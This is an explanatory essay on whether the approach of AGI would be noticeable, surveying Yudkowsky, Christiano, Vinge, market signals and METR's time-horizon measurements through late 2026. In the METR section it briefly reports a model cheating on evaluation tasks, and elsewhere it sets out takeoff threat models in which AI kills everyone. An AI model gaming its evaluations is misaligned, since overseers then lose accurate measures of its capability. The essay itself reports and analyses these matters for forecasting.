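# Would people notice general AI coming? The sense of imminence and AI forecasts

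## What the question is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. People have argued for decades about when somebody will build it. A smaller argument is about whether the last years before AGI would feel any different, to researchers or to the public, from the decades before them. If they would, a person who noticed the difference could reasonably conclude that AGI is near. Otherwise, a year that feels ordinary is no evidence that AGI is far away.

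For most of that time nobody could test any of this against events, but September 2026 offered a partial test. On 3 September the AI company OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he expected people to find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old could do but Astra could not. Not much happened outside the industry. Nvidia's shares slipped 2% on the next day of trading (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*), and most Americans went back to work as usual after the Labor Day weekend.

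Well-informed people looked at the same system within a few days of each other and formed opposite impressions. Some of them may be wrong about the system. They may also mean different things by AGI, or rely on impressions that would be much the same whether AGI was already here or thirty years away. We need some terms to tell these possibilities apart.

### AGI, approach, arrival and timeline

Most definitions of AGI require AI that matches a vast range of human cognitive skills, as Fortune (2026) noted in March, but researchers disagree about the details, and those details change the date of its arrival by years. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system must be capable across many kinds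 of work and must do that work without a person directing every step. Another common definition requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks to make that standard concrete, including writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has a much lower standard for AGI. He treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes his view that AGI arrived with those models, so anyone still waiting for it in 2026 had missed it by at least three years. A person's sense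 that AGI is near can be right or wrong only once they say which definition they mean.

Superintelligence is AI much better than people at almost everything, which is a step beyond general AI. A good deal of the talk in late 2026 is about superintelligence, and Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now call it "AGI."

The approach is the stretch of years before AGI exists. The arrival is the point, if there is one, when it first exists. A timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, usually given as a probability for each year or as a median date, by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

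Median dates can make forecasters seem further apart than they are. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together two AI forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, though these are somewhat different events. Both also gave odds that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put this at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%, and they agreed that the gap was not huge. A timeline is a probability distribution over many years, so a sign that general AI is near matters to the extent that it should shift that distribution.

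### Four kinds of sign

A subjective sign of imminence is a feeling or impression, rather than a measurement, that someone takes as evidence of how near AGI is. A sense that AGI is far away also counts.

Some of these signs come from how hard the work feels to the people doing it. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that AGI is "still a long, long way off for lots of good technical reasons". On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but stressed that it took months of steering by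 an exceptionally talented mathematician. Marcus argued that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician. Marcus was judging how far off AGI is by how much human effort the proof took, and effort can be a poor guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces a comment in which the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky says that, only a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

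Another question is how impressive a system seems to its user. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch, told the model to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas, chose a service that would alert equipment sales reps to upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick concluded that this is "almost" AGI, for a definition limited to intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. A programmer who uses AI models daily went further in *AGI is Here*, arguing that AGI has arrived because he can delegate more to them than he would expect of a junior engineer. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI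 when it was unfashionable, has used Astra and told Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself, only faster.

Even people who use AI every day disagree about how close general AI is. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay forecasting superintelligence by 2030, a reader called Jim asked whether he had a real job that involved using AI every day, because Jim did and was seeing nothing of the kind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied that he does use it daily and also finds it worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6, he said, "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". A user's impression of AI therefore depends partly on the work they use it for.

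People also go by the mood of the field or the press. Goertzel remembers that in the 1990s, when funding and confidence were low, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines got a reputation as "a nutcase". By November 2026 the mood had reversed. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that recent events were leading him to think that monumental changes might come within months rather than years. In Mowshowitz's summary of his thoughts in *AI #196*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responds to the autumn's run of AI proofs with a two-word expletive, used four times. Moods are hard to count because they spread from person to person. Häggström says that a podcast interview with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano contributed to his own change of mind, so the two men's alarm is not two fully independent observations.

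Finally, people take AGI to be near if the world seems to be changing, and far if it doesn't. Marcus reasons this way about the singularity, the supposed point beyond which nobody can predict or control the progress of AI. He doubts that it has come, partly because employers are still boasting that AI has let them cut staff and then quietly rehiring people. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a person passes the point of no return but "everything still seems the same as before". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* includes both remarks. Marcus treats an unchanged world as evidence that the singularity hasn't come, but if Bostrom's comparison is right, the world would seem unchanged whether it had come or not.

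### How measurements differ

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked an OpenAI model to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. In the same conversation, he pointed to a measure of investors' expectations, the real interest rate, which is the return on government bonds after inflation. If investors expect AI to speed up economic growth, real rates should rise too, by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Company heads who talk of 10% growth are therefore describing a world with real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that to spending on data centres, but Astra's release hardly moved them. He also cited work by two MIT economists, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term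 Treasury yields had on average fallen slightly around major model releases.

The main difference between a measurement, such as a bond yield, and a subjective sign, such as Halperin's three hours with the playlists, is that anyone can look up the measurement and get the same number he did. But measurements can still be hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI into a game-like environment it has never seen, without instructions, and checks whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version and 99.9% on a setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. Both scores are sound, but ARC Prize did not conclude from either that Astra is AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made the general point to Information Age that a high score on a benchmark establishes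 strong performance on that benchmark.

The Riemann proof falls somewhere between the two. Yudkowsky said that people had named it more often than any other mathematical result as an advance warning of dangerous AI, and people can know that it happened without relying on a feeling. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and how independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it within a day. So Yudkowsky and Marcus could both accept that the event had happened, but they still disagreed about what it implied.

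### Three questions that people run together

"Would we notice AGI coming?" can mean at least three things.

The question can mean whether the signs would differ between a world with AGI two years away and one with AGI thirty years away. It is not obvious that work in the nearer world would feel easier or that its newspapers would be more excited. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, gave Live Science a reason to doubt it. On an exponential curve, he said, what lies ahead always looks impossibly steep and what lies behind always looks flat. A quantity that doubles every year, for example, will grow by its entire present size in the next year, whether it is year five or year fifty. Someone who feels that they are at the critical point would therefore have felt it anywhere on the curve. This assumes that progress is exponential and that people judge it relative to where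 they stand. If they respond to particular milestones instead, such as losing a job to a machine, the feeling may be stronger at some points than at others.

The question can also mean whether anyone could read the signs. A difference may be too faint, or too well hidden inside a company, for anyone to detect. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay did much to popularise the singularity, thought the event that set it off would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". The exchange between Patel and Jim suggests a related difficulty, since two attentive people can interpret the same systems in opposite ways.

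The question can also mean whether people would act on what they had read. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, distinguished this from noticing. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, and said that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong "and to respond in an appropriate way". Either failure could happen without the other. Many people noticed the surge of AI mathematics in October 2026, but that did not settle what anyone should do. Christiano called the surge "an extremely alarming warning shot" for them in a lecture, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Marcus thinks people could still switch the technology off and that greed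 is the main reason they do not, though he also believes that no singularity will come this decade.

Much confusion comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Even if people would ignore a warning, there could still be one. The fact that bond yields barely moved in September shows that nothing important had happened only if we assume bond traders would have recognised it. A forecaster only needs the signs to differ and someone to be able to read them, but a government that plans to wait for a signal before it prepares needs favourable answers to all three questions.

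### Four views

One view is that nothing will feel different until the end. Its best-known proponent is Yudkowsky, whose 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that no sign will make it common knowledge that the time to act has arrived.

Others expect AGI's approach to be obvious, because AI somewhat short of AGI would already be transforming the economy. Christiano argued for a version of this in a 2018 essay on how fast AI would take off. Halperin's argument about interest rates also fits this view, since it implies that bond prices would reflect large effects once investors expected them.

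A third group thinks there is no distinct moment of arrival to notice. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (2026), the novelist Robin Sloan accepted that AGI had come, and added that "when exactly it arrived, we'll never know". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, prefers to talk about a "continuous ramp" of superintelligence, and Windows Central reports that he suggested AGI may already have gone by without anybody realising.

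The remaining view is that people close to the work can sense how near AGI is, even if they cannot prove it to outsiders. Brockman spoke in this spirit when he said of Astra, "for me personally, I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither his statement nor Huang's gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, so anyone who accepts either claim is mostly trusting the judgement of someone who has worked closely with many models.

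Some of these views are compatible. Someone could think that general AI is obviously approaching and that its arrival will have no definite date, which seems to be roughly Altman's view. Yudkowsky's view is harder to reconcile with Brockman's, at least if Brockman's sense of the matter is meant to persuade other people.

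## Nothing will feel different until the end

Yudkowsky makes two claims in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017). The first is that, to nearly everyone, the years just before AGI will feel much like the decades before them. The second is that no sign will make it common knowledge (something everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows) that people can act on AGI without embarrassment. Grace (2021), an AI forecasting researcher, takes the title to mean the second claim, which Yudkowsky supports partly with a 1968 experiment on how groups react to smoke. The first claim has separate arguments, which would matter even to a forecaster who did not mind looking foolish.

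### Why two years can feel like fifty

When asked how far off a technology is, a researcher often thinks "I don't see how to do it" and turns that thought into a number such as fifty years. Yudkowsky argues that researchers have the same thought whether the technology is fifty years away or two. It goes away only once they see how to do it, and by then little time is left. His examples are Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who each thought their own breakthrough remote or impossible two or three years before achieving it. People also said "fifty years" when it was true, so a listener learns little from hearing it.

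AGI can seem far off for so long partly because a technology arrives when the people who know the most can build it, while everyone else judges from what they know themselves. Suppose AGI needs ten insights, and the leading group has nine of them while a typical researcher has heard of five. The typical researcher would think the work is half done, when the leading group may be a year from finishing. To correct for this, the typical researcher would have to allow for ideas they have never come across, and Yudkowsky thinks hardly anyone does. He adds that to estimate the distance well, researchers would need to know which insights are missing and how hard each is to get. They are unlikely to know that until they have almost all of them.

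This argument allows an exception for people who know how to build the technology. Three months before his reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was decades away, because by then he knew how to get it. So Yudkowsky expects people inside the leading project to notice something shortly before the end, and he puts the limit of confident prediction at one or two years. It therefore matters how many people count as insiders. Fermi's group worked in wartime secrecy, but the leading AI companies of 2026 sell many of their models to the public, so outsiders can at least see what the technology does, even if they don't know how the next version will work.

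Yudkowsky also argues that how hard the work feels is poor evidence of how far away AGI is. Companies pay senior engineers to do what is barely possible that year, so work at the frontier feels hard every year, however close AGI is. Better tools later make the same work routine. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how old a result in neural networks had to be before one computer science graduate could reproduce anything of that age in a week. The most common answer was five years. He did not know the respondents' credentials, but the figure matched his own impression. If it is about right, a researcher who forecast in 2012 that AGI was far off because the work felt hard was judging from results that a graduate could reproduce in a week by 2017.

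I find no gap in this argument as far as feelings go, but it says little about researchers who keep records.

  

Anyone can write down what takes a team three months this year and check how long the same job takes three years later. The speed-up will be visible no matter how hard the team's work feels at the time. Yudkowsky's question about the graduate and the week is a rough version of this test. But the test only measures the speed of progress, and a forecaster also needs to know how much progress remains.

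### What a solved task reveals

Yudkowsky thinks AI's achievements, like people's feelings, are a misleading guide to how close general AI is. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task needs or whether a shortcut exists, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overrated.

If experts expect each of ten tasks to take twenty years, but the true figures are spread evenly from five years to thirty-five, a machine will manage the easiest one after five years. Observers who still trust the original estimate will think that AI has made twenty years of progress in five, when that task was just easier than expected and progress has not sped up. This mistake becomes less likely as machines manage more of the tasks. By year twenty they can do about half, and the experts' estimate proves right on average. A run of successes in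 unrelated tasks is therefore stronger evidence that AGI is near than a single success, which is only weak evidence.

Yudkowsky gives chess as an example of an overrated task. Some people had expected that a machine would need something close to general intelligence to become world champion. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using techniques that were hard to apply to anything else. Yudkowsky thinks people learned much more about chess from the win than about progress in AI.

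Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, the program the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. After reading the paper on its design, he judged that DeepMind had applied fairly general methods to Go. This suggested to him that existing methods would go further towards generality than he had expected, and that the human brain's ability to learn was easier to match. To a newspaper reader the two events looked the same, because in both a machine beat a champion. They differed in their methods, which experts can argue about. He concedes that anyone could still reply that Go had simply turned out to be easy. We have only one Earth to observe, so we can't check whether a Go victory reliably comes ten years before AGI.

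AI enthusiasts have long complained that people move the goalposts by no longer calling something AI once a machine can do it. Yudkowsky replies that the sceptics have a point, because a machine that did something impressive in 1974 probably did it with a simple trick.

 

The discount has limits, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied to Yudkowsky the same month in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, describing views on which a success like Go should shift timelines only slightly. A commenter objected that people can explain away any achievement by saying "the problem was easier than we thought", and pointed out that nobody can consistently let failures lengthen their timeline while refusing to let successes shorten it. If seeing a result would move an estimate one way, not seeing it has to move the estimate the other way, at least a little.

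### The two-year question

Yudkowsky once attended a panel where famous AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than they had talked about AGI. They said that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and that no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding.

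Yudkowsky doesn't name the conference, but the story fits a panel on human-level AI at Asilomar, California, on 7 January 2017. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, among the panellists, and Yudkowsky among the attendees. Yudkowsky recalls that Hassabis's presence made the question riskier, because Hassabis might have told DeepMind to do whatever the others called impossible. If the date is right, the two years ended in January 2019.

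A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. People get nearly all of these right, and random guessing gets half. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces how machines caught up. The best entry in a 2016 competition scored 58%. In 2018, systems built on BERT, a language model, did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. One system reached 72.5% in May 2019, another reached 89.0% on a related set of questions in June, and a third reached 90.1% in November. The panellist was right by about five months.

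Yudkowsky had thought the prediction looked worse than that. He wrote that a breakthrough came within months of the panel, and he cited a paper from about that time with scores of up to 70%. This seems to conflict with *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), which dates the first better-than-chance result on the original 285 examples, a score of 57.1%, to 2018. The earlier paper may have used different questions.

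The sudden rise in the scores supports Yudkowsky more than its date does. Someone who checked them in 2018 would have seen almost no progress, but a year or so later machines were close to human level. He expects AGI to surprise most people in much the same way.

The schemas are also a good test of his selection effect. Their creators had hoped that a machine would need common sense to solve them. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of them, Ernest Davis, that engineers would solve this narrow problem with clever tricks and make no progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Marcus, concluded in 2022 that Hofstadter had been right. On their account the schemas were another case like chess. But the systems that solved them were large language models, and some people called later models of that family AGI in 2026. With hindsight the result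 looks more like AlphaGo, because the method turned out to be useful for much else. The scores were public, and people who had studied the test for a decade still thought the scores showed very little about common sense.

Automating the dishes took longer. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) reports that Figure AI released a video on 27 January 2026 in which a humanoid robot worked for four minutes without human help, emptying a dishwasher, putting the dishes in cabinets, refilling the machine and starting it. This was the company's own demonstration, and other robots may have managed the task earlier. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes the lack of data on error rates, and Futurism's *Take My Money* adds that the robot might not do as well in a messier kitchen. A month later, *For $20,000,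 a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reported that a home robot offered for such chores still needed help.

So both cautious answers seem to have held up for the two years, but nobody could have told which feat would come first from how impressive each one sounded. Machines passed the language understanding test in under three years, even though understanding language sounded central to intelligence. Putting away dishes sounded trivial, but a machine doing it was still notable enough nine years later for a company to make a video of it.

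Yudkowsky cares more about the silence than about the answers. He argues that a person who knows what AI will be unable to do in ten years should have something ready to say about the next two. He took the silence as a sign that the panellists' confidence about AGI did not come from any model of progress.

Mowshowitz thinks this is unfair. To answer well, a panellist has to decide what "very confident" means (some people use it for 90%, others for 99%), think of many feats, estimate the odds of each and pick the least impressive one that qualifies, and nobody has done all that in advance. Answering is also risky, because a panellist who rules out a feat will be embarrassed if someone achieves it and gets little reward for being right. Mowshowitz thinks a silence followed by two tentative answers is how people behave when they are thinking.

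He also denies that a long-range forecast has to rest on short-range ones. Someone might expect machine learning to keep producing surprises but never lead to AGI, for example because AGI needs a different kind of thought. A commenter compared this to predicting the climate without being able to predict the weather. Besides, any panellist who was sure that AGI was decades away could have answered at once by naming AGI itself. They could not find the *least* impressive impossible feat on the spot, because that requires knowing exactly where the limits of the next two years lie. People can lack that knowledge and still have good reasons to think that something much harder is far off. The silence does show that they had little idea of what the next two years would bring, and Mowshowitz, despite his objections, agrees with Yudkowsky that most talk about distant AGI does not come from models of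 progress.

### Conditions that come too late

Yudkowsky says that leading researchers have already explained, in articles playing down AGI, what would convince them that it was near. He lists three conditions:

- They can see for themselves how to build AGI with their current tools.
- Their own work no longer gives them the sense that everything is difficult.
- They are very impressed by how smart their AI is, in ways that still seem magical to them because they don't know how to engineer them.

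A researcher who meets the first condition, seeing how to build general AI, is already at the end, because only the building remains. Most researchers may meet it even later, because the leading group will see how to build it before they do. Researchers may never meet the second condition, that their own work no longer feels hard, while people still do the research, because employers will keep paying them to do whatever is still hard. The third condition is an AI that seems smart in conversation, and Yudkowsky treats such an AI as already AGI.

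That last step now looks doubtful. Plenty of people in 2026 find AI models impressive to talk to, and many of them still deny that the models are AGI. Perhaps Agüera y Arcas is right and the deniers have missed its arrival. But if the deniers are right, an AI can seem smart in conversation years before AGI, and the third condition was met early enough to serve as a warning. Not everyone took it as one, because people who got used to fluent conversation started asking for other things, such as a competent video editor.

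Yudkowsky foresaw this kind of argument. He wrote that even in the last years or months before general AI, some people would point to whatever AI still could not do, and he guessed that they would mention writing computer science papers and holding a sensible conversation. People in 2026 make the same kind of argument about different tasks.

Yudkowsky's predictions about the general mood were less accurate. He imagined that even after a flood of papers in which AI met one frightening challenge after another, some sober people would say only that AGI was perhaps fifteen years away. He also expected the heads of major AI groups to keep mocking the worry. By the autumn of 2026, Häggström was writing about timelines of months, and Brockman was saying that AGI was here. Yudkowsky had allowed that the signs might become blatant very soon before the end, so his view holds if the end is close. If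 AGI turns out to be twenty years away, the mood changed much too early, and it would be a poor guide for a different reason than the one he gave.

### Is silence evidence?

An AI practitioner, whom another commenter addresses as Sarah, replied to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. She accepted that a secret project might be far ahead of anything published, but she thought Yudkowsky was making too much of the possibility. The lack of evidence for such a project is weak evidence that none exists, and someone who gives it no weight can keep believing in a hidden breakthrough whatever happens.

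She also had a test for whether secret research was far ahead of published research. When she read new papers from the top conferences, she was surprised by how much AI could do about as often as by how little. For instance, programs for picking out partly hidden objects in images were much worse than she had expected. If secret research were far ahead, she would not expect that mixture, unless the people hiding it were more strategic than people usually are.

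Her principle is correct, but how much a year without a clear sign should lower the odds that AGI is near depends on how often outsiders would see one. Suppose they would see a sign in half of the cases where AGI is two years away, and in almost none where it is thirty years away. A year without a sign should halve the odds that AGI is near. If they would see one in only a tenth of the near cases, the same year should lower the odds by a tenth. Yudkowsky gives reasons to think the true figure is low, including secrecy and the trouble outsiders have in telling which results are signs, but none of these reasons shows that it is zero.

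Sarah's own forecast was weaker. She felt confident that strong AI would not come within five to ten years using only concepts already in print in 2017. Nine years later, some well-informed people say that AGI has arrived. Others disagree, and newer ideas may have been essential, but her confidence still looks too high. She based it partly on how poorly AI systems at the time applied what they learned from one problem to another. To her credit, she also admitted that her answers contradicted each other when people pressed her for dates. She did not dispute the essay's title, since a quiet year can be some evidence that AGI is far off even if there will never be an alarm.

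### Symptoms first, then a surprise

Vinge (1993) held a milder form of the view long before Yudkowsky's essay. In *Technological Singularity*, he expected the approach of superhuman intelligence to have visible symptoms. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small elite had truly productive jobs and the old predictions of mass technological unemployment came true. Ideas would spread faster, and even the most radical would soon be commonplace. Science-fiction writers were already beginning to feel unable to see past a certain point in the future, and he thought people in other creative fields would come to feel the same. He also thought that if hardware stopped improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, it would be a sign that the singularity might never happen.

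Vinge thought the event could still surprise the researchers, and he imagined one of them protesting that all the previous models were catatonic and that the team was only adjusting some parameters. An observer could see from symptoms such as automation and the faster spread of ideas which way the world was heading, but would get little idea of the date. Both were already under way when Vinge wrote, so they could do little to distinguish a world two years from the event from one thirty years away. He said only that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

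Vinge's researcher is surprised because the AI suddenly goes from doing nothing interesting to being able to outthink its makers. If AI improves in smaller steps, each new model follows others that were nearly as good and already in use. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026 might still be surprised by what the next model could do, but would already have seen earlier models do interesting things.

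## The approach will be plain to see

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) based a forecast on those earlier models. He argued that somebody will make a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody makes AGI itself, and that this version would transform the world almost as much. People would therefore live through years of enormous, obvious change before AGI existed.

Christiano calls his view "slow takeoff", where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The name can mislead anyone watching for signs, because a slow takeoff in his sense means AI has larger effects sooner.

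Christiano's main reason for expecting a gradual takeoff is financial. Anyone who could raise a given sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that could only transform it, and then made extraordinary profits for six months. Developers want their systems to be useful, so they rarely miss a cheap and very large improvement. Christiano accepts that there are exceptions, the biggest being nuclear weapons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

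### How much warning the economy would give

Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows roughly 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious even to non-economists.

Economic growth has sped up before. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, the next 600, then 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. But the 15-year doubling ended in 1975 and later doublings have been slower, so AI would have to restart the acceleration.

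Even if Christiano is right, the warning could be short. A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace people at any work, so total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. Four years before that year begins, AI produces only about 1% as much as people. If human output stays flat, the world economy then grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in successive years, and then by 100%. With a little ordinary growth in human output, this meets Christiano's test. The public would see perhaps three years of plainly abnormal growth.

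But *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until just before it transforms everything. By the same arithmetic, if AI output grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, world growth goes from about 1% to 11% to 100% in successive years. AI improves steadily, but the public sees only one strange year beforehand, and Christiano's test fails. The approach will be visible only if AI improves steadily and its output grows slowly enough for its early effects to show up in the economy.

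### The 2021 debate

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in an online chat in September 2021. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay on trend until AI abruptly killed everyone. He said much of the delay in the modern economy comes from waiting for permission. If an AI could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients would hardly get it any sooner, because nearly all of the wait is for approval. He thought the company that ended the world might also have the technology for a true self-driving car, but regulators would still be a few years from approving it.

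He also denied that a slightly worse version of a technology has slightly smaller effects. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas came out a year earlier and did a tenth of its transactions. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not aeroplanes that flew a bit more slowly. In a nuclear pile, a chain reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, and grows without limit if it is 1.001 times the size. The first almost-critical pile came only about an hour before the first critical one.

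Yudkowsky's favourite example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are built much alike, but chimpanzees have nowhere near a tenth of our technology. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines, whereas AI developers do select for usefulness. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that forgot to hire salespeople. It could multiply its sales overnight by hiring some, but few companies make that mistake. Yudkowsky answered that humans, however they came about, show that a fairly small change in design can produce a much more general mind. That seems right, but we can't infer from it whether a competitive industry would stumble on such a change late and all at once.

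Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about AlphaGo. Christiano thought it had jumped ahead of earlier Go programs because a large laboratory had moved into a field previously led by individual programmers. He expected that by the time anyone built AGI, the industry would have invested trillions of dollars and already made most of the easy leaps. Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the right place. He thought the dangerous system could be an odd prototype outside the main areas of investment, just as the Wright Flyer accounted for a tiny part of all spending on vehicles.

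Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything to bet on, because both expected fairly smooth progress in the near term. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, "these worlds look the same until you are dead". Years of smooth progress are therefore poor evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a real disagreement when they discussed investment. Christiano predicted that Google would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, that chip manufacturing would expand hugely, and that trillions of dollars a year would eventually go into AI, mostly in the hope of future profits. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The next day he allowed that the trillion dollars might be invested and the decisive prototype might still appear somewhere else. That position is coherent, but it means an investment boom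 can no longer be strong evidence against his view.

### METR's time horizon

World output is a late and indirect sign. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tries to track the models themselves. Its main measure is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task a model is expected to complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, has the models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a model will succeed half the time. A twelve-hour horizon means the task would take a person twelve hours, though the model may need far less time.

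The measure is attractive because it puts very different systems on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get nearly full marks on an ordinary benchmark, and that scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. METR's original study used 170 tasks, lasting from a few seconds to eight hours. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that GPT-2, from 2019, could do none of the tasks that took people more than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Between the two releases, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

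The length of the tasks that AI models could complete then grew faster. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March and put it at sixteen hours or more. Anyone watching for general AI could look up these figures and see them rising.

But METR can measure a model's ability only if some tasks are too hard for it, and it was running out of such tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks that was not enough, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now treats any value above 16 hours as unreliable, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. In June, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from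 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The low figure would mean no progress since Opus 4.6, and the high one would mean a doubling about every month.

On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

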